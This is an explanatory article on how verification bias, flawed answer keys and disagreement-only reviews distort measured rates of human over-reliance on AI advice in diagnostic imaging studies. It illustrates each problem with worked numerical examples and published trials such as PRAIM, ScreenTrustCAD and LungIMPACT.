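The researchers had not told the radiologists how many of the women had cancer. The researchers think the radiologists gradually noticed that the proportion was high and became more willing to recall women. Part of the difference may have other causes, since these were not the original radiologists and they lacked the earlier images and medical histories that help to rule out cancer.

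The laboratory setting may even have reversed the AI's effect. The researchers had used a threshold from an earlier study to match the software's specificity to that of the average radiologist in ordinary screening, and the software shifted the laboratory readers' decisions towards that setting. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had previously found and found 16 they had previously missed. The original radiologists had been less sensitive than the AI, so the same software might well have helped them find more cancers.

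People can also decide differently when they know they are being tested. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, a 2019 laboratory study, five radiologists with no limit on recalls recalled between 18.5% and 34% of the women, compared with a usual rate of about 10% at a first screening in Australia. The radiologists knew that no patient would have to come back, and they may have expected the set to contain extra cancers.

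The researcher also decides how obvious the planted errors are. *EduPanel* (2026) altered some of an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the altered rating was two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. The overall catch rate of 44% therefore depends on the mix of small and large errors the researchers chose.

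*Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that experiments with artificially high error rates show that readers are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in practice. That seems right. The effect could be larger in practice, because people who keep getting bad advice may grow suspicious of it, whereas radiologists whose software is nearly always right have little reason to check. It could also be smaller, because radiologists may take more care when a real patient could be harmed.

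### Cases that never enter the set

Verification bias can enter an experiment before participants make any decisions, because researchers can only use cases with a known answer. If the answer has to come from a tissue sample, the test set will contain only patients whose doctors were worried enough to take one.

Cortes, Hrabak and colleagues (2026) found this problem throughout research on thyroid nodules, lumps in a gland in the neck. Their review, *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, covered 49 studies of nodules with inconclusive needle biopsies. Only surgery settles whether such a nodule is cancerous, and the studies generally left out patients who had not had surgery. Cortes and colleagues judged 31 of the studies to be at high risk of bias for this reason.

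The nodules that doctors judged harmless and left alone were probably mostly benign, so excluding them makes cancer look more common than it is. In the studies of AI-assisted ultrasound that the review summarises, 38% of nodules were cancerous, compared with a usual risk of 20% to 30% for nodules of this kind. A higher share of cancers makes positive results more likely to be correct and negative results less likely to be. Cortes and colleagues also expect it to inflate sensitivity.

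An experiment that used such a set to study people's reliance on AI would probably distort both main error rates. All the cancers in the set would have already worried a doctor, so participants would find them easier to spot, and the omission error rate would be too low. The benign nodules would look unusually suspicious, since surgeons had removed them. Participants would be more inclined to believe a wrong flag on one of these, and the commission error rate would be too high.

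Al-Bazzaz and colleagues largely avoided this bias by using a regional cancer registry to identify cancers. The original radiologists had recalled 232 of the 379 women with cancer. If the researchers had accepted only cancers discovered through a recall, the set would have excluded the other 147, and the original radiologists' measured sensitivity would automatically have been 100%.

Selection can also make a test set too hard. Zhao and colleagues describe a study of oesophageal cancer that used 48 normal scans and 52 cancers, all of which the hospital's radiologists had missed at first. Unaided readers did so badly that the study was an outlier in the review. Such a study can show whether AI helps with overlooked cancers, but its omission error rate is a poor guide to the rate for cancers in general.

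Another solution is to have experts label every case, whether or not anybody ordered a further test. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) did this for an experiment with 180 radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They explain that most chest conditions have no definitive test, and that where one exists, whether a patient gets it depends on what a radiologist recommended. They therefore built their answer key from the assessments of five experienced chest radiologists. This removes the bias from selective testing, but the key includes any mistakes the panel makes.

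### When the key repeats the AI's mistakes

An answer key can share the AI's mistakes, just as a panel can, and so hide over-reliance. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) describe how this can happen in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. Developers train an AI on a public collection of labelled images, and researchers then test people with images and labels from the same collection. If the original labellers tended to overlook faint signs of disease, the AI will learn to overlook them too, and the key will mark the AI's misses as correct.

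Suppose people make yes-or-no decisions on 100 cases and the AI is wrong on 20 of them. The answer key repeats the AI's error on 8 of those 20 and is right on the other 92 cases. People follow the AI on 10 of the 20, including 6 of the 8 where the key is wrong.

| | In truth | According to the key |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the AI is wrong | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong advice followed | 10 | 4 |
| Over-reliance | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% | 4 ÷ 12 = 33% |

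In the other two of the eight cases, people correctly rejected the AI's wrong advice, but the key scores both decisions as mistakes.

A wrong key also distorts comparisons between people and the AI. Suppose people also accept the AI's advice on 72 of the 80 cases where it is right. They then make 82 correct decisions, against 80 for the AI alone. Scored against the key, however, people get 86 and the AI gets 88. Both scores rise because people and the AI get credit for errors that match the key's, but the AI gets more. A researcher would conclude that people should defer to the AI more often, when in fact they were slightly more accurate than it was.

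A study can also overstate over-reliance if the key's mistakes fall on cases that the AI got right. Suppose the key is wrong on 8 of those 80 cases instead, and people followed the AI on 7 of the 8. Recorded over-reliance is then 17 ÷ 28, or 61%. Both keys are 92% accurate, so a reader cannot tell from a key's accuracy alone whether a study has overstated or understated over-reliance.

### The same decisions scored against two keys

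Baltay and colleagues tested how much the choice of key matters. They asked 51 Hungarian secondary-school students, none with medical training, to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. In a crossover design, each student judged all the images twice, once with an AI and once without, at least four weeks apart and in random order. When students had the AI, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final one.

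Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), with grade 1 meaning doubtful signs. The 50 images came from a public collection, in which 25 of them were labeled grade 0, 25 were labeled grades 2 to 4, and none were labeled grade 1. The researchers had trained the AI on other images from the same collection. They chose these 50 so that, judged by the labels, the AI missed eight cases of disease and raised seven false alarms.

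To make a second answer key, a radiologist and two trainee radiologists graded the images without seeing the labels, the AI's output or the students' answers, then met to settle their disagreements. They gave 23 of the 50 images a grade of 1. They also found disease in five images that the collection labelled healthy, but did not change any label from diseased to healthy.

Accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI when answers were scored against the collection's labels, and the odds of a correct answer were 1.23 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.40). The panel's key, with the 23 indeterminate images left out, gave a smaller rise, from 78.4% to 80.8%. The odds ratio was 1.16 (0.93 to 1.45), which is compatible with no effect. Both of these accuracies are only slightly higher than the 77.8% a student would have scored by answering "osteoarthritis" every time, because the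 panel found disease in 21 of the remaining 27 images.

The two odds ratios are close, and a result based on 27 images is less certain than one based on 50. When Baltay and colleagues scored the same 27 images with the collection's labels, they got a similar ratio of 1.14. So the fall came more from dropping the indeterminate images than from correcting labels. Some benefit may also be real, because by the panel's key, 61 answers still improved and 40 got worse after students saw the AI.

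On the 23 indeterminate images, students who saw the AI's verdict changed 116 wrong answers to right ones and only 26 right answers to wrong ones, as scored by the collection's labels. The AI seemed most useful on the images that the panel could not classify. But it had learned from the collection's labels, and moving students towards those labels is evidence of better diagnosis only if the labels were right.

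Measured over-reliance fell from 15.6% to 7.8% when Baltay and colleagues changed the answer key. Leaving out the indeterminate images lowered it to 11.4%, and relabelling the other images lowered it to 7.8%. These are percentages of all decisions made with the AI. As a percentage of the decisions in which the AI was wrong, over-reliance fell from about 52% to 44%, and then to 35%.

The relabelling shows both distortions from the invented example. The AI had labelled three of the five relabelled images diseased, in agreement with the panel, so 101 decisions on those images were rescored from over-reliance to correct. It had labelled the other two healthy, which matched the collection's original label, so 51 decisions on them were rescored from correct to over-reliance.

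### What to do with cases that have no clear answer

Researchers who score yes-or-no decisions can leave out indeterminate cases, count them as healthy or count them as diseased. Baltay and colleagues tried all three. The table converts their counts into the two error rates. Each denominator is the number of AI errors multiplied by 51, the number of students.

| The 23 indeterminate images | AI misses | Wrong AI flags | Omission error rate | Commission error rate |
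|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 6 | 0 | 107 ÷ 306 = 35% | Cannot be calculated |
| Counted as healthy | 6 | 9 | 107 ÷ 306 = 35% | 247 ÷ 459 = 54% |
| Counted as diseased | 20 | 0 | 533 ÷ 1,020 = 52% | Cannot be calculated |

The students' answers are the same in every row. Under the first and third rules, all of their over-reliance consists of accepting the AI's failure to notice disease. Under the second rule, 70% of it consists of accepting false alarms. Baltay and colleagues therefore do not treat the direction of the errors as a finding about behaviour. The accuracy result was steadier, since the AI's benefit was not statistically significant under any of the three rules.

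None of the three rules is clearly best. Leaving the cases out avoids inventing an answer but removes the images on which people may most want advice. Counting them as healthy follows cautious clinical convention, while counting them as diseased gives an upper limit on how much disease people could have missed. A researcher who picks a rule after seeing the results can largely determine which kind of error people seem to make, so it is safer to fix one rule in advance and also report the results under the other two.

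The choice of key affected other conclusions too. More extraverted students were less accurate when scored against the collection's labels, and this association remained significant after a correction for testing several traits. Under the panel's key, the association was no longer significant and its direction reversed. Baltay and colleagues draw no conclusion about personality from this, which is sensible with 51 students and six traits.

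### How far the experiment goes

Baltay and colleagues call the panel's key "a competing expert reference, not a demonstrated improvement", and do not claim that it corrected errors in the collection's labels. The panel's members agreed poorly before they met, with a kappa of 0.18 across the five grades and 0.38 on whether disease was present. They sometimes gave different final grades to images that had received identical initial ratings. They also graded more severely on average than the collection's labellers, so the two groups may simply have used different thresholds.

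The study also does not show that the AI had inherited the collection's mistakes. If it had, we would expect it to agree with the collection's labels where the panel disputed them. It did so on 17 of the 28 disputed images (61%), compared with 18 of the 22 undisputed ones (82%). The researchers had also fixed the number of misses and false alarms when they selected the images, so the set cannot be used to tell which kind of error the AI tends to make. The experiment is good evidence that two answer keys made by experts can lead to different conclusions about the same decisions, but much weaker evidence about why.

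Researchers can check how much their results depend on the answer key by scoring the decisions against more than one. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analyses with a key built from their participants' assessments, leaving out those of the person being scored. In *EduPanel*, the finding on experts' ability to detect planted errors held under five ways of constructing the ground truth. Large planted errors probably help here, because a rating that is four points off is likely to be wrong by any reasonable standard, which is not true of subtle errors.

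Cases that researchers write themselves, like those in the prescribing experiment, avoid most of these disputes because nobody has to vote on the right answer. But they cannot show how people use advice on blurred or borderline images, where experts disagree.

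## When only flagged cases are confirmed

Answer keys exist only for prepared test cases. In ordinary practice, researchers learn the truth about a case only if somebody orders a confirmatory test, and clinicians mostly order one when something already looks wrong. A study that relies on those tests has partial verification, meaning it checks only some of its cases against the reference standard.

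The other cases usually go unchecked for good reasons. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives several. A doctor can biopsy a bright spot on a scan, but if the scan shows no spots, there is nowhere to put the needle. Angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels, can cause serious complications, so doctors now consider it unethical to use it to look for lung clots in low-risk patients. Some people don't have the test even when they qualify for it. In one prostate cancer study, 145 of 1,000 men met the criterion for a biopsy, and 54 of them never had one.

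The trouble starts when researchers calculate error rates from the checked cases as if these were typical of all the cases.

### What happens with a single test

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy to everyone with an abnormal scan, and most of these patients agree to it. A few people with normal scans also have a biopsy.

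| Scan | People | Had a biopsy | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 35 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and was normal in 35 of 60 people without cancer, a specificity of 58%. But three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with only a tenth of those with normal scans. Suppose that, for each scan result, cancer was as common in people without a biopsy as in people with one. The 100 abnormal scans would then include about 67 cancers and the 400 normal scans 50. Sensitivity would be 67 ÷ 117, or 57%, and specificity 350 ÷ 383, or 91%. The scan would therefore miss many more cancers and raise far fewer false alarms than the biopsied cases suggest.

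Both distortions come from the lack of biopsies in the bottom row. All the cancers the scan missed are in that row, so most of them drop out of the sensitivity calculation and sensitivity comes out too high. The healthy people the scan correctly cleared are there too, and without them specificity comes out too low.

In 1983, Begg and Greenes published the classical account of this bias, with a method of correcting it. Alonzo explains in *Verification Bias* (2014) that their method assumes only the test result affects who gets checked. If that is true, the people checked after each result are a fair sample of everyone with that result, and the cancer rate among people biopsied after an abnormal scan needs no correction. Of those 75 people, 50 had cancer, and this 67% is a fair estimate for all 100 people with abnormal scans.

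The effect can be just as large in real studies. The table shows two studies of heart tests, both with angiography of the heart's arteries as the reference standard. Alonzo describes the first, which used ultrasound images of the heart under stress. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe the second, which used SPECT, a type of nuclear scan.

| Test | Patients | Had angiography | Sensitivity before and after correction | Specificity before and after correction |
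|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress ultrasound | 487 | 78 | 74%, 24% | 65%, 94% |
| SPECT | 14,273 | 1,853 | 98%, 65% | 13%, 67% |

The corrected figures may also be wrong, because doctors choose patients for angiography partly by their symptoms and history. But Alonzo shows that the uncorrected figures for the ultrasound test cannot both be right, whichever of the 409 unchecked patients had heart disease. A specificity as low as 65% would require more than 320 of the 379 unchecked patients with normal results to have heart disease, and sensitivity would then be 16% at most.

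*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) uses another set of SPECT results to teach correction methods. Of the 2,688 patients, 471 had angiography, and all but 44 of those had abnormal scans. The uncorrected sensitivity of 97.5% counts as missed only the five of those 44 patients in whom angiography found disease.

The diagnostic odds ratio, a common summary of accuracy, conceals the bias completely. It is the product of the correct results divided by the product of the incorrect ones. In the example from Cronin and Vickers, it is (50 × 35) ÷ (25 × 5) = 14 both before and after correction, because the correction scales up both numbers in a row by the same factor. Two reviews used this ratio to compare published studies with and without partial verification, and found almost no difference. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that opposite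 errors in sensitivity and specificity may have cancelled out. The reviews are therefore weak evidence that partial verification is harmless.

### A person and an AI looking at the same cases

When a person has AI advice, a case can draw attention because the AI flagged it, the person acted on it, or both. Researchers can measure different things depending on which of these leads to a check.

In a new invented cohort of 10,000 cases, 200 have the problem. The AI flags 180 of these 200 and wrongly flags 980 of the other 9,800.

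| AI | Person | Problem present | Problem absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Acted | 171 | 196 |
| Flagged | Did not act | 9 | 784 |
| Silent | Acted | 8 | 88 |
| Silent | Did not act | 12 | 8,732 |

The person follows 196 of the 980 wrong flags (a commission error rate of 20%), fails to act on 12 of the 20 problems the AI missed (an omission error rate of 60%), and dismisses 9 of the 180 correct flags (a wrong rejection rate of 5%).

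Now suppose researchers do not know which cases have the problem and must rely on a confirmatory test that is always right. Under Rule A, only the cases the person acted on get the test. Under Rule B, every case that the AI flagged or the person acted on gets it.

| | Truth | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases checked | All 10,000 | 463 | 1,256 |
| Commission error rate | 196 ÷ 980 = 20% | 196 ÷ 196 = 100% | 196 ÷ 980 = 20% |
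| Wrong rejection rate | 9 ÷ 180 = 5% | 0 ÷ 171 = 0% | 9 ÷ 180 = 5% |
| Omission error rate | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 0 ÷ 8 = 0% | 0 ÷ 8 = 0% |

### Checking only what the person acted on

Rule A is close to ordinary medical care, in which women the radiologist recalls have further tests and the others go home. Under this rule, a wrong flag is discovered only if the person followed it, so the apparent commission error rate is 100% by construction, whether the person followed one of 980 wrong flags or all of them. The two zeros in the Rule A column are equally uninformative.

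Researchers can still learn from these checks. Of the 367 flags that the person followed, 171 (47%) were correct. Of the 96 times that the person acted without a flag, 8 (8%) uncovered a real problem. Both figures are accurate and help a clinic decide whether its follow-up tests are worthwhile. The 53% of followed flags that were wrong is easily mistaken for the commission error rate, which is the share of wrong flags that the person followed.

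Checking some of the dismissed flags reduces the bias only gradually if the researchers pool all the results. If they tested a random tenth of the dismissed flags as well as all the followed ones, the apparent commission error rate would be about 71%. Testing a quarter of the dismissed flags would bring it to 50%, and testing half would bring it to 33%.

Checking a different set of cases can produce the opposite error. Suppose the flags are warnings about prescriptions, and a hospital pharmacist reviews only the warnings that doctors override. The pharmacist would find that 784 were wrong and 9 were correct. Because the doctors followed none of them, the commission error rate would appear to be 0% and the wrong rejection rate 100%. Two hospitals with identical doctors and software could therefore report commission error rates of 0% and 100% only because one reviewed overridden warnings and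 the other reviewed followed ones.

The German breast-screening study PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection*, comes close to Rule A. Its software includes a "safety net". The radiologist first reads the mammogram without seeing any marks. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious but the AI rates the mammogram as highly suspicious, an alert appears, and the radiologist accepts or rejects it. A group of radiologists then discusses each suspicious case and decides whether to recall the woman.

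Radiologists saw alerts on 2,233 examinations and accepted 1,077 of them. Of the women whose alerts were accepted, 541 were recalled and 204 had cancer. The clinics had no routine reason to test the women whose alerts were rejected, and Eisemann and colleagues say they do not know whether those rejections were correct. They planned to check after two to three years of follow-up.

A rough calculation suggests that this uncertainty affects the wrong rejection rate much more than the commission error rate. It treats accepting an alert as acting on it, and assumes that the women whose alerts were accepted but who were not recalled were all healthy. If none of the 1,156 rejected alerts was correct, the radiologists accepted 873 of 2,029 wrong alerts, a commission error rate of 43%, and made no wrong rejections. If one in twenty of the rejected alerts was correct, the commission error rate would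 be 44%, but the wrong rejection rate would be 58 ÷ 262, or 22%. Most of the alerts were wrong in either case, so a few dozen undetected cancers barely change the number of wrong alerts but substantially increase the much smaller number of correct ones.

### Checking everything that either one flagged

To follow Rule B, researchers would have to test another 793 cases in which the person dismissed a flag. They would then measure both the commission error rate and the wrong rejection rate correctly, because these rates concern only cases that the AI flagged, and the researchers would have tested all of those.

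Researchers who compare two screening tests often use the same design, giving the reference standard only to people who are positive on at least one test. Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997) explain in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* that this design gives unbiased estimates of the ratio of the two tests' sensitivities and the ratio of their false alarm rates, but no direct, unbiased estimate of either test's own sensitivity or false alarm rate.

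Their result applies to a comparison between the AI alone and the person working with it. In the invented cohort, the AI flags 180 real problems and the person acts on 179, so the ratio of the person's sensitivity to the AI's is 0.99, however many problems both missed. The AI raises 980 false alarms and the person 284, a ratio of 0.29. A researcher can therefore correctly conclude that the person catches almost as many problems as the AI with 71% fewer false alarms.

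The absolute sensitivities would be too high. Rule B finds 188 real problems instead of 200, so the AI appears to catch 96% of them instead of the true 90%. An error of six percentage points may be tolerable in many studies, but the same 12 missing cases reduce the measured omission error rate from 60% to zero.

### Why omission errors stay hidden

Every omission error is a double negative, a case that neither the AI nor the person flagged. Researchers who test only flagged cases will therefore find none of these errors, even with a better test or a larger panel. The only AI misses they find are those the person caught, so the person appears to have caught every one.

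If *h* is the number of real problems hidden among the 8,744 double negatives, then:

omission error rate = *h* ÷ (*h* + 8)

Rule B establishes the 8 but provides no information about *h*. The table shows how much depends on it.

| Problems among the double negatives | Share of the double negatives | Omission error rate | AI's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 20% | 95% |
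| 8 | 0.09% | 50% | 92% |
| 12 (the true number) | 0.14% | 60% | 90% |
| 32 | 0.37% | 80% | 82% |
| 72 | 0.82% | 90% | 69% |

The omission error rate rises from 0% to 90% while the share of double negatives with the problem stays below 1%. Clinicians may be right that almost everyone in this group is healthy and still miss most of the problems that the AI misses.

Some researchers assume that there are almost no hidden cases. In PALMS, a cervical screening study, everyone had three tests, but only people with at least one positive result had the reference standard. According to *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology*, the chance of disease after three negative results was nearly zero, so the researchers could estimate absolute accuracy as well as ratios. This assumption can be reasonable for estimating sensitivity if the tests together catch nearly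 all the disease. It cannot be used to estimate an omission error rate, because the numerator consists entirely of the few cases that the assumption treats as zero.

PRAIM shows that even a small number of undetected cancers could matter in practice. Besides raising alerts, the software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal, including 154,891 among the women screened with AI support. The radiologists nevertheless recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, so the AI's only known misses in this group are the ones the radiologists caught. About 153,000 women were tagged as normal and not recalled. If 20 of them had cancer, or about one in 7,600, the radiologists would have missed half of the cancers in the examinations that the AI tagged as normal.

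There is good evidence that double negatives include cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a study of 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The researchers ran Google's AI on the old images. It detected 25% of the interval cancers, which are cancers found after a negative screening and before the next one. Both the original readers and the AI therefore missed the other 75%. The readers had worked without AI advice, so this figure is not an omission error rate. Some of the tumours may have been invisible, or not yet present, when the women were screened.

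### When extra checks make the rate too high

Clinics do test some double negatives, most often because the person develops symptoms. The results give researchers some information about the hidden group, but they can mislead researchers in the other direction.

Suppose that 87 of the 8,744 double negatives in the invented cohort have symptoms and are tested, and that 4 of the 12 missed problems are among them. A researcher who treats the 87 as a random sample would reason as follows:

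1. The test found the problem in 4 of 87 double negatives, or 4.6%.
2. If the same is true of all 8,744, about 402 of them have the problem.
3. The person caught 8 of the AI's misses, so the omission error rate is 402 ÷ (402 + 8), or 98%.

The true rate is 60%. The estimate is too high because people with symptoms are much more likely to have the problem. Of the tested double negatives, 4.6% have it, compared with 0.14% of all double negatives, so the researcher overestimates the number of hidden problems by a factor of more than 30.

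A more cautious researcher might count only the four problems found. The omission error rate would then be 4 ÷ (4 + 8), or 33%, which is too low because the other eight are still hidden. Both researchers have the same 87 test results, and neither can tell from those alone how far off the estimate is.

De Groot and colleagues point out that the size and direction of the bias depend on how clinicians selected the cases to check. If selection depends on symptoms as well as on the test result, even the figures that stayed accurate in the single-test example become unreliable, including the share of positive results that are correct. Analysts can correct for symptoms if someone recorded them, but they cannot tell from the data whether unrecorded factors also affected selection.

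ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast-screening trial, illustrates how such an extrapolation can mislead for flagged cases too. Two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of them flagged an examination, it went to a consensus discussion, where radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened to examinations that only one reader flagged.

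| Flagged only by | Examinations | Recalled | Cancer found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 1,886 | 86 | 19 | 22 |
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 | 9 | 3 |

The 22% applies only to the 86 cases selected in the discussion, which were presumably the most suspicious, and not to all the flags raised by the AI alone. If the other 1,800 women had cancer at the same rate, there would be nearly 400 more cancers, far more than the roughly 235 that the trial found among all recalled women.

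Comparing the two rows is more informative. The radiologists recalled a much smaller share of the women whom only the AI had flagged, but found cancer far more often in those they did recall. This suggests that they demanded stronger evidence before acting on the AI's flag than on a colleague's, and so may have dismissed some correct flags. The number is unknown because the 1,800 women who were not recalled did not have the confirmatory tests.

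### How common the problem is

The best count of partial verification in medical imaging is now old. *Verification bias an underrecognized source of error* (Petscavage, Richardson and Carr, 2011) examined four radiology journals from November 2006 to October 2009. Of the 776 papers that used sensitivity or specificity as an outcome, 211 (27%) had potential verification bias. The share ranged from 13% to 36% across the four journals. Only about 36 of the 211 papers (17.1%) acknowledged the bias. The survey identified study designs that could produce biased results, but did not measure how far off each result was.

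More recently, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies of AI in breast screening with about a million examinations and called verification bias the main limitation in the reference standards. Seven studies looked up women with negative screening results in a cancer registry. The other six reported only cancers detected at screening, so they could not count the cancers among the double negatives. The review also says that 11 of the 13 studies included interval cancers, which contradicts the count of seven. Seven is more likely to be the intended number, because the discussion repeats that six studies did not have this follow-up.

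This problem affects the review's main result less than it would affect an omission error rate. Sossavi and colleagues found that screening with AI detected 1.01 times as many cancers as screening without it (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). Researchers can calculate this ratio without knowing how many cancers everyone missed. However, many of the studies simulated screening with AI by running it on old mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues point out that in such studies the outcome is usually unknown when only the AI found the image suspicious, because the original radiologists had not sent those women for further tests. If some of these women had cancer, the simulation does not count those cancers as detected by the AI.

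There is less evidence from other fields. *Diagnosis Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Endometrial Cancer*, a review of 13 studies of cancer of the womb lining, rated six at high risk of bias for the flow and timing of patients through the study. In some of these, the reviewers could not tell whether all patients had received the same reference standard. But the rating also covers unclear delays between the AI's assessment and the reference test, so fewer than six studies may have a verification problem.

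## Reviewing only the cases where person and AI disagree

Many studies check a case only if the person and the AI reached different conclusions. The researchers send every such case to an expert or a further test and count all the others as correct.

Reviewing only the disagreements saves a great deal of work, since the person and the AI disagree on only 889 of the 10,000 cases in the previous section's invented cohort. The method also seems fair, because it picks out possible mistakes by either side. And a conclusion that two sources share is usually more believable for it.

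But reviewing only disagreements treats agreement as proof of correctness, and people can agree with the AI because they followed its advice. A person who acts on a wrong flag (a commission error) agrees with the AI, and so does a person who overlooks a problem the AI missed (an omission error). The reviewer therefore never sees either kind of error.

### An old method from laboratory testing

Laboratory scientists argued about this practice, called "discrepant analysis", in the 1990s. Researchers were comparing new DNA-based tests for chlamydia with an older standard that was sometimes wrong. If a new test found an infection that the older standard had missed, the comparison would wrongly count it as a false alarm. To avoid this, researchers ran a third test on the samples where the first two disagreed and used it to correct the older standard's results.

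In *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, Hadgu (1996) objected that this made the new tests look more accurate than they were, even when the third test was perfect. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) confirmed that the bias usually favours the new test. Its size depends on the accuracy of all three tests and on how many samples are positive. The estimate of sensitivity is especially vulnerable to bias when few samples are positive.

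The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, rejected the method in its 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. In the guidance's example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people and disagree on nine. A perfect third test shows that the new test was right about eight of the nine.

| New test | Scored against the older test | After resolving the disagreements | Truth |
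|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 40 ÷ 44 = 91% | 45 ÷ 46 = 98% | 44 ÷ 51 = 86% |
| Specificity | 171 ÷ 176 = 97% | 174 ÷ 174 = 100% | 168 ÷ 169 = 99% |

The correction brings the specificity estimate closer to the true value but moves the sensitivity estimate further away. This happens because both tests are wrong about seven of the 211 people on whom they agree, including six who have the disease. Nobody retests those seven, so the six with the disease count as healthy.

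According to the guidance, even a coin toss would improve the apparent agreement between the tests. Retesting only the disagreements can raise agreement but never lower it. Tossing a coin for each of the nine disagreements would raise agreement from 95.9% to about 98% on average.

The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disagreements alone. It requires researchers to use a true reference standard as the third test and to apply it to at least some cases where the first two tests agree. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues list modified versions of discrepant analysis that check some agreements, but think more research is needed on whether these remove enough of the bias.

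Some laboratories still revise their agreement figures after retesting only the disagreements. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes further testing of 62 disagreements, 34 of which remained unresolved, and then reports that agreement on positive samples "improved" to 95.3%. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* handles disagreements more carefully. It reports that a third test matched the new system's result in 55 of 86 disagreements, but it leaves the original results unchanged because the third test was used only on disagreements and could also be wrong.

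### What the method does to the two error rates

The objection is stronger when the two sources are an AI and the person it advises, because the person can adopt the AI's answer. Two laboratory tests may fail on the same difficult sample, but neither result influences the other.

Suppose a reviewer who is always right checks the 889 disagreements in the invented cohort, and the researchers count the 9,111 agreements as correct.

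| | Truth | Disagreement-only review |
|---|---|---|
| Commission error rate | 196 ÷ 980 = 20% | 0 ÷ 784 = 0% |
| Omission error rate | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 0 ÷ 8 = 0% |
| Wrong rejection rate | 9 ÷ 180 = 5% | 9 ÷ 376 = 2% |
| All errors by the person | 305 | 97 |

Under this review, the 196 wrong flags that the person followed count as real problems, and the 12 problems that both missed count as healthy cases. The review treats every agreement as correct, and 97.7% of them are. But the other 2.3% contain all the commission and omission errors in the cohort.

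The method also favors people who defer to the AI. A person who copied the AI in every case would have made 980 commission errors and 20 omission errors, but the review would have recorded none because there would have been no disagreements. If a hospital monitored its staff this way, their recorded errors could fall simply because they had stopped checking the AI's advice.

A review of disagreements can still show whether the person or the AI is right more often. In the cohort, the person is right in 792 of the disagreements and the AI in 97, so the person makes 695 fewer errors. That difference is accurate because the errors they share cancel out, but the ratio of their errors is overstated. In the disagreements alone, the AI makes about eight times as many errors as the person, while across all cases the AI makes 1,000 and the person 305, a ratio of just over three. The FDA likewise warns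 in its guidance that resolving disagreements cannot show the relative size of the difference.

### LungIMPACT and the cancers that nobody flagged

Most studies that review only disagreements cannot find out what they missed. An exception is LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five National Health Service trusts in England. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by primary care services and taken between July 2023 and December 2024. AI software marked possible abnormalities on the images, and the radiologists and specialist radiographers who wrote the reports could see its output in both arms.

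The arms differed only in whether the software also moved suspicious X-rays up the queue. On days when it did, the median wait for a report fell from 47 to 34 hours, but patients did not get CT scans or lung cancer diagnoses significantly sooner.

Woznitza and colleagues also compared the AI's output with each report, finding by finding. The two differed on at least one finding in 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). Experienced thoracic radiologists or reporting radiographers at each trust reviewed 26,505 of these. The other 1,756 went unreviewed because the trial capped reviews of common, less serious findings. The 65,065 X-rays where the AI and the report agreed on every finding did not get this review.

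The trial followed patients until June 2025 and recorded lung cancers whether or not the AI and the report had agreed. Woznitza and colleagues classified each of the 558 cancers by whether the AI and the report had found anything abnormal on the X-ray.

| Report | AI | Lung cancers | Median days from X-ray to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
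| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

If every normal report on a patient who turned out to have lung cancer counts as a miss, people missed 86 cancers (53 + 33). Reviewing only the disagreements could find at most 53 of these misses. It would not find the other 33 (38%), because the AI result and the report were both normal.

The effect on the omission error rate is greater. The AI's output was normal for 55 of the cancers, and the report was also normal for 33 of those, an omission error rate of 60% (95% confidence interval roughly 47% to 72%). Reviewers who checked only the disagreements would find only the other 22 cancers, for which the report was abnormal, so the rate would appear to be 0%.

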